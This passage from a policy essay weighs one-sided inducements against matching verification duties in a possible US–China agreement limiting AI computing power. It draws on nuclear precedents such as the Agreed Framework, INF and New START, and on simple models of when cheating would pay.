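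ByteDance and Tencent would get most of the benefit of American chips, but Huawei would have to build the governance features, and it loses customers when H200s arrive. Officials who want to support Huawei could easily see both as losses for China. To work, an inducement would have to offer something those officials want themselves.

Washington was not a reliable supplier either. Between April 2025 and November 2026 it blocked one chip, allowed it, offered a better one, and then restricted another route to American computing power. That last restriction, the Commerce Department's November rule, requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act, which may pass this month, would restrict chip sales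 further. Chinese officials would have good reason to discount a promise of American chips for the next five years.

A bigger offer might have worked better. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips cost more than three times as much as H200 servers on the unofficial market, and Beijing might value chipmaking equipment more than any chip, because equipment would help it become self-sufficient. But Congress is least willing to allow sales of Blackwell chips and chipmaking equipment. The H200 sales also don't show that matching obligations would last longer, because no one has offered Beijing any American restraint.

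### Nuclear agreements of both kinds

The closest historical example of a one-sided inducement is the Agreed Framework, which the United States and North Korea signed in October 1994. North Korea froze its plutonium programme and promised to dismantle it later. In return, an international consortium would build two nuclear power reactors less suited to making weapons material, and the United States would arrange 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. Washington also promised to improve relations and give assurances that it would not use nuclear weapons against North Korea, but it accepted no limits on its own arsenal.

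International inspectors watched the freeze for eight years, and North Korea never finished the two larger reactors it had been building. But the new reactors it had been promised were far behind schedule. The target date was 2003, and the consortium did not pour the first concrete until August 2002. Republicans had won control of Congress less than three weeks after the signing, and American funding for the oil was often delayed. Meanwhile, North Korea was seeking another route to a bomb. In October 2002, American officials accused it of secretly working on uranium enrichment. The oil shipments stopped, and North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

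The bargain with North Korea failed largely because neither side was very confident that the other would finish it. The monitoring was also too narrow, covering the frozen sites much better than possible secret ones. Rewarding North Korea in advance can't explain the failure, because it was not due to receive key parts for the reactors until inspectors had accounted for its past nuclear work.

Another payment worked much better. In 1993 the United States agreed to buy fuel made from 500 tonnes of Russian bomb-grade uranium over 20 years. Russia diluted the uranium in stages and received money as it delivered the fuel, and the last shipment arrived on schedule in 2013. Each delivery put some bomb material beyond easy reuse, so Russia could not take back what Washington had already paid for. Governance features on chips differ because they are useful only if they keep reporting.

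Two-sided agreements have ended too. One was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987 and which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The same ban applied to both countries, but the Soviet Union had more missiles to destroy. By 1991 it had destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846.

In 2014 Washington accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. It stayed in the treaty for five more years while trying to bring Russia back into compliance, then left in August 2019. Russia denied the charge and accused the United States of its own violations. American officials also complained that the treaty did not bind China, which had built many missiles of the banned kind. A chip agreement could face a similar complaint if a third country became a serious competitor.

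New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Inspectors stopped their visits in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, citing American support for Ukraine, and Washington later stopped sharing most of its data in response. The treaty expired in February 2026, the latest date its terms allowed.

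Russia promised to keep to New START's limits after suspending the treaty, and American officials saw no large build-up beyond them in 2023. This restraint continued for a time without inspections because both countries could still watch each other's missile silos and submarines from space. A chip agreement would have no such fallback, since satellites can't show what a data centre is computing. If the attestation reports stopped, each government would soon know very little about the other's compliance.

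INF lasted almost 32 years and New START 15, compared with eight for the Agreed Framework. These figures suggest that deals with matching duties last longer, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The uranium purchase, also an inducement, lasted the full 20 years that its designers intended. The two treaties also bound rivals with similar arsenals, while the Agreed Framework tried to disarm a small, isolated state that feared an attack. And for much of the 1990s and 2000s, neither Washington nor Moscow badly wanted more of the weapons that the treaties limited, whereas Washington and Beijing both want more AI.

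### How a matching deal could collapse

If a verification-based agreement broke down, both countries could quickly switch their unrestricted chips to forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie note that the danger of such a sudden race might help to prevent it. If the risk of catastrophe after a collapse were 25% instead of 10%, a cheater would need an 89% chance of winning, rather than 74%, for cheating to be worthwhile. But greater danger deters only a government that is thinking clearly. It doesn't prevent the agreement from collapsing by mistake, and it makes such a collapse more harmful.

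False accusations of cheating could be common. Memory repairs have already caused genuine Nvidia chips to fail attestation. If each government had a 5% chance every year of wrongly concluding that the other had cheated, and left the deal when it did, the deal would have only a 36% chance of lasting ten years, even if both sides complied throughout. A false accusation could also end a one-sided inducement, but the result would probably be a halt in sales rather than a race.

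A ruleset-based agreement is less likely to collapse this way, but one party might escape the rules while the other stayed bound. The risk depends on how it escapes. If engineers had to open chips one by one, the cheater would gain computing power slowly and might get caught early. If a software flaw freed so many chips at once that the cheater had a 90% chance of winning, cheating would be worth 1.22 in Aarne and Petrie's example, well above the value of staying in the agreement.

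Aarne and Petrie think that a deal could recover from a violation that hadn't created too large an advantage, though the discovery of one secret data centre would make people wonder whether there were others. The government whose side cheated could accept more intrusive inspections for a while to rebuild confidence. This seems possible after a minor breach by a company, but it is harder to imagine after a state-run project, because the inspectors would be asking to see what the government had tried to hide.

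Exit terms also matter. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviewed earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none defined when it would have achieved its purpose and should end. Their exit terms mainly covered how a dissatisfied member could leave. For AI, Finke recommends an agreement with a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify when development could safely resume. Members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

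With a fixed period, cheating becomes more tempting as the end approaches, as in the illustrative comparison. Finke adds that companies that expected the limits to lapse would spend the last months preparing to expand. Negotiators could reduce this problem by deciding on an extension well before the deal expired.

Finke suggests four months' notice for withdrawal, based on the time the fastest builders have needed to complete a frontier data centre. That would let members respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. The notice would help less against a member that already has the data centres, because it could start using its chips for forbidden work on the day the notice expired. Both governments would need plans for that day, and making those plans could look like preparation to cheat.

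### Combining matching duties with a payment

A deal could combine the two approaches by putting the same duties on both countries' chips and adding an inducement for whichever government found the equal terms unattractive. If Washington's lead makes it reluctant, Beijing could offer extra inspections of its data centres or a steadier supply of the rare-earth metals whose export it restricted in 2025. Beijing would probably want relief from export controls at the same time, so both sides might have to make concessions.

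American chips would be an awkward inducement for China to accept a limit on computing power, because they would bring China closer to the limit and reduce the American lead. In Aarne and Petrie's model, however, the smaller lead would make the deal more stable. If extra chips raised China's chance of winning from 20% to 30%, racing would be worth 0.95 to Washington instead of 1.08, and Washington would prefer to stay in the agreement. The arithmetic is sound, but no member of Congress is likely to vote to give up part of the American advantage just to weaken Washington's own incentive to race.

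Rented computing power would be easier to withdraw than chips. Under the November rule, Washington could license data centres outside China to serve Chinese companies for a few months at a time, and renew the licences only while Chinese data centres kept supplying valid reports. If the reports stopped, the access would end, and there would be no American chips in China to recover. Chinese companies already rent a great deal of computing power abroad. Beijing's effort to reduce its dependence on American technology suggests it would still see rented access as a weak reward.

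A wider group of countries could offer a more durable inducement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes proposals to share AI resources and technology with countries that sign an agreement, and to restrict trade in AI products with countries that don't. Members would receive the benefits only while they stayed in the agreement, so no country could collect them in advance. The threat of losing that trade would have little effect on China unless Washington first allowed more of it.

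Payments are safest when they buy something that is hard to undo, as the uranium purchase did. Washington could help pay to refit older Chinese chips with security hardware, releasing the money as inspectors tested each batch. Beijing could still stop sending reports from those chips later, but it would have to do so openly or break into the enclosures. A matching duty works better for continued reporting, because each government can stop its own reports as soon as the other does.

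Negotiators would also have to decide whether the duties should end if the payment stops. Suppose, again for illustration, that the matching duties have a 90% chance of surviving each year and the payment has an 80% chance, since it depends on Congress and the chip market. If the two are separate, the duties have a 59% chance of lasting five years. If the end of either would end the other, and their risks are independent, the chance falls to 19%. Beijing would prefer to link them so that it could punish Washington for stopping the payment. A compromise would be to suspend only the extra steps that the payment had bought, such as the refitting, and have both countries keep reporting.
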